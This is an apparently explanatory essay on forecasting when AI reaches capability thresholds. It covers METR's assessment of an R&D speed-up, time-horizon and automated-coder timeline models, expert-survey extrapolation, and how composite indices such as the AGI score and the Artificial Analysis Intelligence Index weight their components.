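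The main argument against the claim that a system has passed the threshold is that the benchmark record may show a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Anthropic's Mythos model had a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, he estimates a speed-up of only about 1.4 times. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested before METR's assessment that the jump might be temporary.

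Suppose an index used to rise by 10 points a year. In the latest year it rose by 19, with 14 points from steady progress and five from a single jump. That is 1.9 times the old pace, but if steady progress continues at the same rate without another jump, the index will rise by only 14 points the next year.

The models that Anthropic trained after Mythos are the best evidence on this point. A jump followed by the old trend fits the scores fairly well without these models, but METR found a lasting change more plausible once they were included. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris says METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. This is a fair defence of METR's judgement, but readers can't check that evidence themselves.

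The comparison period can also be disputed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. One possible reason is that Anthropic progressed unusually slowly before October 2025 and then caught up. The threshold also refers to the fastest sustained rate of the past, so if that rate was 10% above the average in METR's comparison period, a speed-up of 1.9 becomes 1.7.

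The index may also be a poor proxy for "overall capabilities", because it mostly covers tasks with checkable answers. METR says this could lead to an overestimate of the acceleration. But the index could also understate the acceleration. Rodriguez notes METR's observation that growth in mathematics scores has hardly sped up even as AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

A reader can combine these views by giving each a weight. Suppose someone thinks there is a 75% chance that METR's analysis is right and a 25% chance that Ord's is. METR's analysis gives a 45% chance of exceeding two, and Ord's gives 5% if the same spread is used around his 1.4. The combined probability is 0.75 × 45% + 0.25 × 5%, or 35%. Someone who trusts the redacted evidence more could reasonably put the probability above one half.

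Based on measured speed alone, the odds that the threshold has been crossed are close to even. The policy's wording makes a crossing more likely, because Anthropic needs only to expect a doubling that is plausibly due to AI. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, although it was not confident of this. If Anthropic expects its next models to raise the speed-up above 2, it has met the first condition even if the true speed-up in October was 1.8.

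### Acting on a probability near one half

Safeguards don't require certainty, or even a probability above 50%. What matters is the cost of each mistake. If needless safeguards cost *C*, and missing ones cost *L* when the system is past the threshold, acting is the cheaper choice whenever the probability *p* of a crossing satisfies

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The company should then act at any probability above 10%, so it should act on every estimate in the table, from 37% to 56%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. The estimates fall on both sides of it, so the decision depends on statistical details that nobody can settle.

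Waiting for a clear measurement is a poor alternative. If the true speed-up is 1.9, evaluators would need an interval about a fifth as wide as METR's to be 95% confident that it is below two. By the time they had one, the speed-up would probably have changed. The threshold of two is also arbitrary. Research at 1.9 times the old pace is almost as dangerous, because it leaves almost as little time to prepare.

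The threshold's purpose is also a reason to act early. METR calls it an early warning threshold, and judged that Anthropic's July models carried low catastrophic risk even if they had crossed it. Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring activity throughout its AI development, by the time it reaches the threshold. These measures take time to build, so a company that waits until it is sure it has crossed the threshold will have them too late.

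If a company instead acted on any possibility of a crossing, every strong model would trigger the strictest rules as soon as the rule-out tests saturated, and staff and regulators would learn nothing from a warning that applied to every model. A company can avoid both problems by tying different measures to different probabilities. It might start building the safeguards once it can no longer put the chance of a crossing below 10%, switch them on at 30%, and publish the estimate with its range each time.

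## The probability of reaching a threshold by a given date

To estimate how likely AI is to reach a threshold by 2028, a forecaster needs to know how capable today's best model is, how fast capability is growing, where the threshold lies on the same scale, and how uncertain the growth rate and the threshold's position are. Two people who agree completely about today's models can therefore publish very different probabilities.

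### A formula for arrival

Suppose capability grows along a straight line, and a forecaster's uncertainty about the growth rate and about the threshold follows two independent bell curves. The chance that AI has reached the threshold after *t* years is then

*P*(*t*) = Φ((*C* + *gt* − *T*) / √((*s<sub>g</sub>t*)² + *s<sub>T</sub>*²))

*C* is today's level, *g* is the expected growth per year, and *T* is the best estimate of the threshold. *s<sub>g</sub>* and *s<sub>T</sub>* are the standard deviations of the growth rate and the threshold. Φ again gives the share of a bell curve below a point. The top of the fraction is how far the expected level lies past the threshold. The bottom is the uncertainty in that distance, which increases with time because an error in the growth rate accumulates each year.

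This example starts with a model at an ECI of 167, the level that Epoch's trend line reached in October 2026, and assumes growth of 15 points a year with a standard deviation of 4. The thresholds and standard deviations are invented.

| Time from now | Expected ECI | Threshold known to be 190 | Threshold 190, standard deviation 15 | Threshold 220, standard deviation 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 167 | 0% | 6% | under 0.1% |
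| 1 year | 182 | 2% | 30% | 1% |
| 18 months | 189.5 | 47% | 49% | 3% |
| 2 years | 197 | 81% | 66% | 9% |
| 3 years | 212 | 97% | 87% | 34% |
| 5 years | 242 | 99.5% | 98% | 81% |

The two-year probability is 81%, 66% or 9% in the three cases, although the model, its growth and the date are the same. A reader who knows only that the best model is at 167 can't tell which probability applies. A forecast of 9% also doesn't imply that the forecaster considers today's models weak.

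Steady growth in capability also produces an S-shaped probability curve. Suppose the threshold is known to be 190 and the expected level rises by 7.5 points every six months. The probability of having reached the threshold rises by 44 percentage points between the 12th and 18th months, by 34 in the next six months, and by only 16 in the third year. A forecaster who gives 2% for one date and 47% for a date six months later therefore isn't predicting a leap in capability.

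Uncertainty about the threshold flattens this curve. The threshold might be far above 190, which lowers the two-year probability from 81% to 66%, but it might also be well below 190, which raises the one-year probability from 2% to 30%. There is a 6% chance that AI has already passed the threshold.

The formula treats an error in the growth rate as permanent. If each year's error were independent instead, the errors would partly cancel. The uncertainty after two years would fall from 8 points to 5.7, and the probability would rise from 81% to 89%. A forecaster has to decide whether a lasting change in the rate, which a new training method might cause, is more likely than an error that affects only one year's figure, such as one caused by the timing of a single release.

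### A forecast to October 2028

In their paper on the method behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues extended the trend in the best models' capabilities by three years. On their original scale, where GPT-5 scores 2.65, the best models had gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. At that rate, they would reach about 4.4 in October 2028. This is a forecast of a capability level. It includes no threshold, so there is no probability of reaching one by a given date.

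To make 4.4 easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues converted it into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their fitted formula for the horizon in minutes, e<sup>3.69*C* − 4.58</sup>, gives about 1,900 hours at 4.4. That is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 working weeks of 40 hours, so the 17 weeks are probably calendar weeks. A reader who took them for working weeks would understate the forecast about fourfold. The conversion also magnifies small errors, since increasing *C* by 0.1 lengthens the horizon by 45%.

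The interval for the growth rate is narrower than the real uncertainty. When Ho and colleagues allowed the growth rate to change, they found growth of 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, and the later rate lies outside their interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The interval measures how precisely one straight line fits the whole record. It doesn't allow for another change of pace, such as a slowdown because computing power grows more slowly or a speed-up because AI does research. If growth continued at 0.69, the horizon in October 2028 would be nearly five times as long as at 0.55.

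Ho and colleagues also ran a backtest, making a forecast from old data and comparing it with what happened. Extending the September 2024 trend would have slightly underestimated progress over the next year, because reasoning models arrived just then. The researchers chose that starting date because it was about the worst possible one. The test therefore shows how large the error can be when the trend breaks, but a single test can't establish how often trends break.

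The forecast has been fairly accurate since then. Based on the paper's values for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, 0.55 units is about 13 ECI points, and Epoch's September 2026 update put the best models' growth at 14 points a year.

A forecaster who watches for the next break will also get false alarms. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but when the pace had not changed, it falsely signaled an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. If a forecaster thought a doubling 20% likely beforehand, an alarm would raise that probability only to about 40%, even if the method never missed a real doubling.

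### From time horizons to a date

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts the automation of programming and of AI research. It comes from the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Its main early milestone is the "automated coder", an AI that an AI company would value so highly that it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecasters start from METR's time horizons and guess the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, the wait is

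months = *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(required horizon / current horizon)

Growing from an 80% horizon of one hour to one of a working year, or 2,000 hours, takes 11 doublings, or 44 months at four months each. Doubling the required horizon adds four months, while doubling the doubling time *d* adds another 44. An error in the growth rate therefore shifts the date far more than an equally large error in the threshold.

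Forecasters disagreed about that rate in early 2026. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months but predicted that it would return to seven months by the end of 2027, as companies became unable to keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes a forecaster who had expected slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 but now expected it to be faster. Eleven doublings take a little over three years at 3.5 months each and more than six years at seven months each.

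The AI Futures model adds several complications to this formula. Growth in computing power and staff may slow, which would delay the date, and AI may speed up its own development, which would bring it forward. The forecasters give each uncertain quantity a range, and the software runs the model many times, drawing new values from these ranges for each run. The probability that the automated coder arrives by a given date is the share of runs in which it does. Some of the ranges come from data, but the AI Futures Project says the rest are intuitive guesses.

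The most disputed of these quantities is how much longer or shorter each doubling is than the one before. The AI Futures Project argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon must become infinite on some finite date, which cannot happen if the doubling time stays constant. If each doubling differed in length from the one before by even 10%, a figure invented for illustration, the total time for the 11 doublings above, starting from four months, would change substantially.

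| Each doubling takes | Time for 11 doublings |
|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 27 months |
| The same time as the last | 44 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 74 months |

In the top row, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, found that replacing his accelerating trend with a steady exponential delayed the predicted arrival of the automated coder by about five years, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of recent models moved the prediction to 2030.

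METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, notes that changing this parameter alone could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value. The theoretical argument shows at most that the horizon's growth must speed up eventually. It doesn't show when, and the speedup might begin only after AI has become an automated coder.

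### Why the medians moved in 2026

The median of a forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the threshold will have been reached. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had switched to METR's new task suite, added three recent models, and cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 months for Lifland.

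Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes log<sub>2</sub>3, or 1.6, doublings, which is about six months at a four-month doubling time. His median moved by about a year and a half, so most of the shift must have come from the other changes. Lifland's median moved at least as far without this change.

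In the simple formula, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 saves about 16 months over 11 doublings. The savings don't add up exactly to the change in the medians, because the full model includes feedback and accelerating growth. But they show that the update combined a new estimate of how fast AI is improving (the shorter doubling time) with a new opinion about how good AI has to be (the lower required horizon).

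The doubling time may also be shorter partly because the test changed. METR acknowledges that its new task suite slightly changes the quantity METR estimates, because it had no strict rule for choosing tasks.

In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project explained why the two forecasters' dates differ. Changing Kokotajlo's doubling time to Lifland's 4.5 months moves his date from June to October 2028. Also changing the required horizon from Kokotajlo's one year to Lifland's 125 years moves it to December 2029, within a month of the date from Lifland's own settings. Lifland thinks an automated coder has to be more reliable and handle longer tasks. The two also count the length of a task differently when many people work on it at once.

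At a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, going from one year to 125 years would take about 31 months, but in the model it takes 14 because later doublings are much faster. Kokotajlo's cut to the threshold, from three years to one, therefore probably saved less than six months in the model itself. The choice of threshold matters less if growth accelerates, but the acceleration is also a guess.

The required horizon is hard to guess because the amount of work an AI can automate isn't proportional to its horizon. METR (2026) points out that an AI with twice the horizon may need half as many interventions from people, but it will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer. Horizons also vary with the kind of task. Redwood Research estimates that 50% horizons on easily checked software tasks are about 20 times as long as on METR's suite. That is 4.3 doublings,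 so at four months per doubling, AI would reach a given horizon on those tasks about 17 months earlier. On tasks that are harder to check, the gap between tests and real work would make the date later.

### Forecasts without time horizons

Kwa's simpler model does not use horizons and has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. Its main quantity is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. This share follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. People do the remaining tasks, which limits the pace, so automating half the work can speed up research by a factor of at most 2, and automating 99% by at most 100.

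Kwa guesses that raising the share from 50% to 73%, one unit of log-odds, takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Going from 50% to 99% takes 4.6 units, which would require between about 1,000 and 240 million times as much. In his model, effective compute starts out growing 13-fold a year. At that pace, with no speed-up from automation, the increase from 50% to 99% would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years.

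Kwa's median date for 99% automation is in 2032. He built the model in about 15 hours and says he doesn't put much weight on the exact date. But he argues that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. Both exceptions are possible, and his model doesn't include a probability for either, so his claim is weaker than saying such researchers will probably arrive by then.

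By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had also become doubtful about relying on horizons, since it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. It added two other ways to locate the threshold: the revenue of the leading AI company, and how much AI speeds up programmers. Its simple version of the speed-up method assumes that the extra speed, meaning the speed-up minus one, doubles at regular intervals. If *u* is today's speed-up and *U* the speed-up at the threshold, then

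months = *d* × log<sub>2</sub>((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

The first row of the table uses Kokotajlo's median estimates, which give a date of around May 2028 for the automated coder when counted from August 2026. Each of the other rows changes one number.

| Speed-up today | Doubling time of the extra speed | Speed-up required | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 32, the full model's median value | 25 months |
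| 2 | 3.5 months, from staff surveys at Anthropic | 20 | 15 months |
| 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study | 5 months | 20 | 33 months |

The required speed-up is no longer the main problem, because raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months to the forecast. But the present speed-up is uncertain. METR thinks its study's range of 1.04 to 1.2 was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

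The evidence for the doubling time is weak. Staff surveys at Anthropic gave a speed-up of 1.25 with one model and 4 with another seven months later, but the first figure is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. The forecasters suspect that staff exaggerate, but point out that most of the growth would remain if the exaggeration were constant. Less of it would remain if the survey's respondents or its method of averaging had changed.

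All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because the same people chose the inputs for each method, and Lifland had seen the simple speed-up model's results before choosing his. The methods also share assumptions about future computing power and research, so a mistake in those assumptions would shift all three dates together.

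The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster at the project, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. His model gave 70% and nearly 90%, but he lowered them because they seemed overconfident. Suppose a reader agrees with Halstead about the technology but thinks there is a 25% chance of a deliberate slowdown that would reduce the 2030 probability to 20%. The reader's overall probability is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%.

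### Whether anyone could recognise an automated coder

Several readers objected to the definition of the automated coder. One commenter on the April update calls the choice between engineers and AI purely hypothetical, arguing that a company that gave up either would fall behind, so imagining both outcomes might not settle which loss would be worse. The commenter also asks how large a loss the company should be willing to accept, since losing all its engineers could be anything from a catastrophe to a relief. Kokotajlo and Lifland's project acknowledges these weaknesses but says the alternatives it considered all seemed worse.

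A commenter on the August update questions the link between speed-ups and layoffs. An AI could make programmers many times faster and still produce nothing without them. To use invented numbers, a company's engineers might write 100 units of software a month without AI and 2,000 with it, while the AI alone would write none.

| What AI produces without engineers | Speed-up for engineers with AI | Automated coder? |
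|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 20 times | No |
| 90 units | 20 times | No |
| 110 units | 20 times | Yes |

In the last row, laying off the engineers would still reduce the company's output by almost 95%. The milestone depends on whether AI alone produces more than people alone, which can't be inferred from a speed-up of 20. The forecasters' full model links the speed-up to the milestone through assumptions about how many tasks AI can do and how well it can do them. Measuring AI's output without human help would test the milestone more directly.

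Another reader suggested comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll for engineers. Anyone with access to the accounts could check this, but spending also depends on prices, and a company might spend heavily on AI that its engineers still have to supervise. Under the existing definition, people could disagree for years about whether the automated coder had arrived, which would make forecasts of its date hard to score even if everyone agreed on what the models could do.

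### Asking experts how far AI has come

The economist Robin Hanson used a much simpler method in 2012, which he describes in *AI Progress Estimate*. He asked experienced researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their field had covered in the past 20 years. He asked about each field as people had defined it 20 years earlier, because a field chosen in hindsight would probably be one that had done well.

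Hanson's answer for AI research on probability was 5–10%. Over the following years, Melanie Mitchell estimated 5% for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation, and Claire Cardie 20% for natural language processing. Wendy Hall said less than 1% for computer-assisted training. Boi Faltings, however, said that constraint satisfaction (finding solutions that obey a set of rules) was already past human level 20 years earlier. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates.

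If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same speed, it needs another 20 × (1/*f* − 1) years. The last column of the table instead assumes that the field's speed has been doubling every ten years, an invented figure, and continues to do so.

| Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at constant speed | Years left if speed doubles every 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 62 |
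| 5% | 380 | 39 |
| 10% | 180 | 30 |
| 20% | 80 | 20 |

If progress continues at a constant speed, modest differences between the answers imply dates centuries apart, but if it accelerates, the same answers imply dates only a few decades apart. Hanson assumed a constant speed. Most of the researchers he first asked had noticed no acceleration, which supported his assumption at the time, though some he asked later had noticed it.

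AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applied the constant-speed method to about 15 of Hanson's responses and to a larger 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Hanson's responses gave a median date of 2392, and the 2016 survey gave 2056. Differences in respondents' experience seem to explain much of the gap. In the 2016 survey, answers from the eight people with at least 20 years in their field implied a date of 2162, while answers from those with less than ten years implied 2044.

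If progress has accelerated, researchers with long careers will report a lower average speed because their careers include more of the slow early years. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress in their field was accelerating. AI Impacts also suggests that newer researchers may overestimate how much recent progress matters. Its calculation assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median field reaches human level. The estimated date could be too early if an essential field lags behind, or too late if a few fields are enough.

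Even a correct speed would need a meaningful scale, because the share of the distance covered depends on how distance is defined, as with the ECI. Two people could give different percentages for the same field if one counted solved problems and the other counted the remaining difficulties. Hanson's method treats those percentages as measurements of the same quantity.

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, published by Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) accepts extrapolation for tasks that AI can already do to some degree but rejects it for tasks that AI can't do at all. If every system scores near zero on a test, a straight line through the scores may put success centuries away, even though scores have often jumped once systems gained a new ability. Erdil points to a 2016 list of what AI could do, which included none of the abilities that stood out by 2025, such as programming, mathematics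 and answering questions.

This distinction supports using trends to forecast progress in programming, where models already complete many tasks. The case is weaker for extending those trends to work such as designing useful evaluations, where METR recently found no successes.

For tasks beyond current systems, Erdil prefers to reason from the human brain and the resources needed to match it. The main unknown is how much computation it would take to discover learning algorithms as good as the brain's. He spreads the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, from roughly what developers have already used (at most 10<sup>30</sup> operations) to 10<sup>45</sup>, an upper limit based on evolution. If developers use 1,000 times as much computation by 2030, they will cover three of those 15 orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by then. Erdil halves this to 10% in case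 the model is wrong, before allowing for factors that would raise it.

Erdil's method doesn't extrapolate from current abilities, but it still needs a growth rate and a position for the threshold. Lowering the threshold's upper limit from 10<sup>45</sup> to 10<sup>40</sup> would raise the probability from 20% to 30%. Evidence about what today's models can do would hardly change either probability, because almost all the uncertainty is about where the threshold lies.

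## How composite indices mix levels, shares and probabilities

Erdil's calculation lists its ingredients, so a reader who disputes one can change it and work out a new probability. A composite index, usually a weighted average, is harder to take apart:

index = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub>*

Each *x* is a component of the index, and the weights *w* add up to 1. The same arithmetic can combine test scores, shares of office work or probabilities, so you can't tell from the formula what the result measures. The ECI differs because Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty from the results instead of setting it by hand.

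### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. One standard version has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones and defined ten domains for machines from the rest, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains. Each domain is worth 10 points out of 100.

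| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| AGI score | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5's 57% is the share of the available marks that it earned. It is neither the probability that GPT-5 is AGI, since the definition requires 100%, nor a forecast. The same paper calls a score of 100% "unlikely in the next year", so a system can score above 50% even when reaching 100% soon is considered unlikely.

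A score of 57% also doesn't mean that 57% of the waiting time is over. The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two models' releases, and at that pace the other 43 points would take until early 2029. But 23 of those 43 points are in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where the score didn't change. Ten of the 30 points gained came from seeing and hearing, which GPT-4 couldn't do. Developers can add those abilities only once, so that part of the gain can't be repeated.

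These scores describe a model from August 2025, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still relies on them. Anyone could grade a newer model, because the framework specifies tasks for people to assess by hand rather than a fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to arrive at different totals, so anyone else who publishes a newer score would need to publish their grading with it.

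### A high average with one domain missing

A system that scores 90% in all ten domains would have an AGI score of 90%, and so would one that scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth.

To see when the difference matters, we can treat a domain score as the chance that a system can handle that domain's part of a task. We assume that the parts are independent and that each task draws its domains at random.

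| Domains that the task needs | Success with 90% everywhere | Success with 100% in nine and 0% in one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 80% |
| 3 | 73% | 70% |
| 5 | 59% | 50% |
| 9 | 39% | 10% |
| 10 | 35% | 0% |

For tasks that need up to three domains, the average predicts success about equally well for both systems. The second system falls behind as tasks need more domains, and it can never do one that needs all ten.

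In practice, the domains a task requires aren't a random selection. GPT-5 scores zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience, and almost any job that lasts for weeks requires it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a score of 90% and zero for memory storage would have a form of "amnesia" that severely limits it. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which fits poorly with a formula that lets strong parts make up for weak ones.

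"A Definition of AGI" weights its ten scores equally to give priority to breadth, and acknowledges that other weights could be reasonable. It offers the total for convenience and recommends publishing all ten scores with it. Google DeepMind's cognitive framework of March 2026 also favours a profile over a single total.

The score depends a good deal on the weights. If memory storage counted for 30% of the score and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together made up half the score, it would score 68%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the psychological theory fixes the list of domains, and so anchors the definition, but leaves the weights and the method of combination to whoever applies it.

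Letting strengths offset weaknesses can be reasonable. Users work around GPT-5's lack of lasting memory by pasting whole codebases into its context, the text a model can consult while it answers. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", consider them inefficient, and expect them to fail on tasks that build up days or weeks of context. But a workaround may be good enough for an afternoon's work, in which case a plain average describes the system better than its weakest domain does.

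### Stricter ways of combining the domains

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the plain average with a family of averages that differ in how heavily they penalise weak domains:

*M<sub>p</sub>* = ((*x*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *x*<sub>10</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / 10)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

At *p* = 1, *M<sub>p</sub>* is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Negative values of *p* give low scores even more weight, and at minus infinity *M<sub>p</sub>* equals the lowest score. Fourati prefers to average *M<sub>p</sub>* over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

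A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so GPT-5's should be 0%. Fourati reports 16% because he avoids this by replacing zeros with a floor of one millionth of full marks. The result depends largely on that floor. With the ten scores in the table above, a floor of a millionth gives 15%, a thousandth gives 31% and a hundredth gives 39%. None of the memory tests could distinguish between these floors, so the 16% is a poor measure of GPT-5.

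Fourati supports his 24% with results from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence because a benchmark's percentages depend on how hard its designers made the questions. An easier set of puzzles would have matched the plain average instead.

Scores under strict rules also depend on how finely someone divides the abilities. GPT-5 scores 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, which covers five skills, but zero on one of them, inferring an unstated rule from feedback. When Fourati applies the geometric mean inside the domain, the score drops to 19% if the skills keep their weights and to 5% if they count equally. With a fine enough division, nearly every system would score zero on at least one skill.

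Taking the lowest score avoids the arbitrary floor but is too coarse to track progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both get 0%, although GPT-4 scored zero in four domains and GPT-5 in only one. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose to 30%, the lowest score would go from 0% to 30%, the geometric mean from 15% to 54%, and the plain average from 57% to 60%. Requiring a minimum score in every domain makes sense as a test of whether a system is general. The average is more useful for tracking progress towards that point, if it comes with a list of the domains still near zero.

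### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, averages benchmark results into an Intelligence Index. On 6 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked first on version 4.1.1 of the index with a score of 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A month later, the model scored 51 on version 4.3.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 (August) | Version 4.3 (September) | Version 5 (October) |
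|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 53 | 57 |
| GLM-5.3 | | at least 42 | 32 |

GPT-6 Astra scored two points higher than Opus 5 on the same version of the index, but a reader who compared Opus 5's 63 in an August article with Astra's 53 in a September one might conclude that Astra was much weaker. No fixed correction can convert scores from one version to another. Between versions 4.3 and 5, Astra gained four points, while GLM-5.3, a downloadable Chinese model, lost at least ten.

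Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index because they were becoming too easy for models. In its note on version 4.2, the company says it had held back updates to keep the index stable while developers launched major models (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It then dropped GPQA Diamond, a saturated set of science questions, and added harder tests modelled on office work. An index has to change its tests to avoid saturating, but then it can't show a trend.

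#### What goes into version 5

Version 5 gives a quarter of the weight to each of four categories. The table follows the description in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

| Category | Test | Weight | What enters the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | A rating from comparisons between models' work |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Share of objectives completed, with zero for a task in which the model breaks a rule |
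| | GDP.pdf | 5% | Share of answers that meet every criterion |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Score from software tests and an AI judge |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Share of attempts that pass |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Share of attempts that pass |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Share of attempts that pass |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 10% | Share of questions answered correctly |
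| | AA-Omniscience | 5% | 100% minus the rate of false answers |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Share of questions answered correctly |

Most of these are success rates, but they define success differently. AA-Briefcase uses an Elo rating, which is also used to rank chess players by their results against each other. Averaging the leader's rating of 1812 with a percentage requires converting it to a comparable scale, and the choice of conversion acts as a second, less visible weight.

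A score also depends on how partial success is counted. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 68.5% on AutomationBench-AA, a set of office tasks in areas such as finance and sales. That figure is the average share of objectives the model completed. In the same attempts, it completed every objective without breaking a rule on 41.6% of the tasks.

The choice of questions also affects a model's score. CritPt v2 has 70 physics problems, but the index leaves out 30 that seven leading models solved at every attempt. Astra gets 72% on the other 40. If it also solves the 30 easy ones, its score on the full set is 84%, and leaving them out lowers its score by 12 points.

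#### Small weights, large effects

A test's weight shows how much it could move the index, but its actual effect also depends on how far apart the models score on that test. Astra's lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was four points on version 4.2 of the index and six on version 4.3 within the same week. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to trace where most of the six points came from.

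| Test in version 4.3 | Weight | Astra's lead on the test | Points added to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding false answers | 5% | 41 points | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 19 points | 1.9 |
| AA-Omniscience, correct answers | 10% | 4 points | 0.4 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 9 points | 0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | 4 points | 0.4 |

The largest contribution comes from a measure with only 5% of the weight, because Astra cut its rate of false answers from 92% to 51%. This improvement matters more than six points suggest to someone who wants a reliable source of facts, and less to someone who checks every answer anyway. The total also doesn't show that Astra did worse than Sol on another test in that version, which covers tasks from 44 occupations.

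#### The gap between open and closed models

When version 5 came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the gap between the leader and the best open-weights model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, had grown from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and the open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. However, Kimi's developer had not yet released the weights. The best model whose weights were already available scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader.

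The scores on individual tests show where the 12 points come from. Kimi is 25 points behind Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench-Science, 31 behind on HLE-Diamond, 16 behind on the physics problems and at least 18 behind on FrontierCode. With the weights above, these four differences add up to at least 11 index points. All four tests were new or revised in version 5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which the company kept from version 4.3, Kimi had the highest score of any model.

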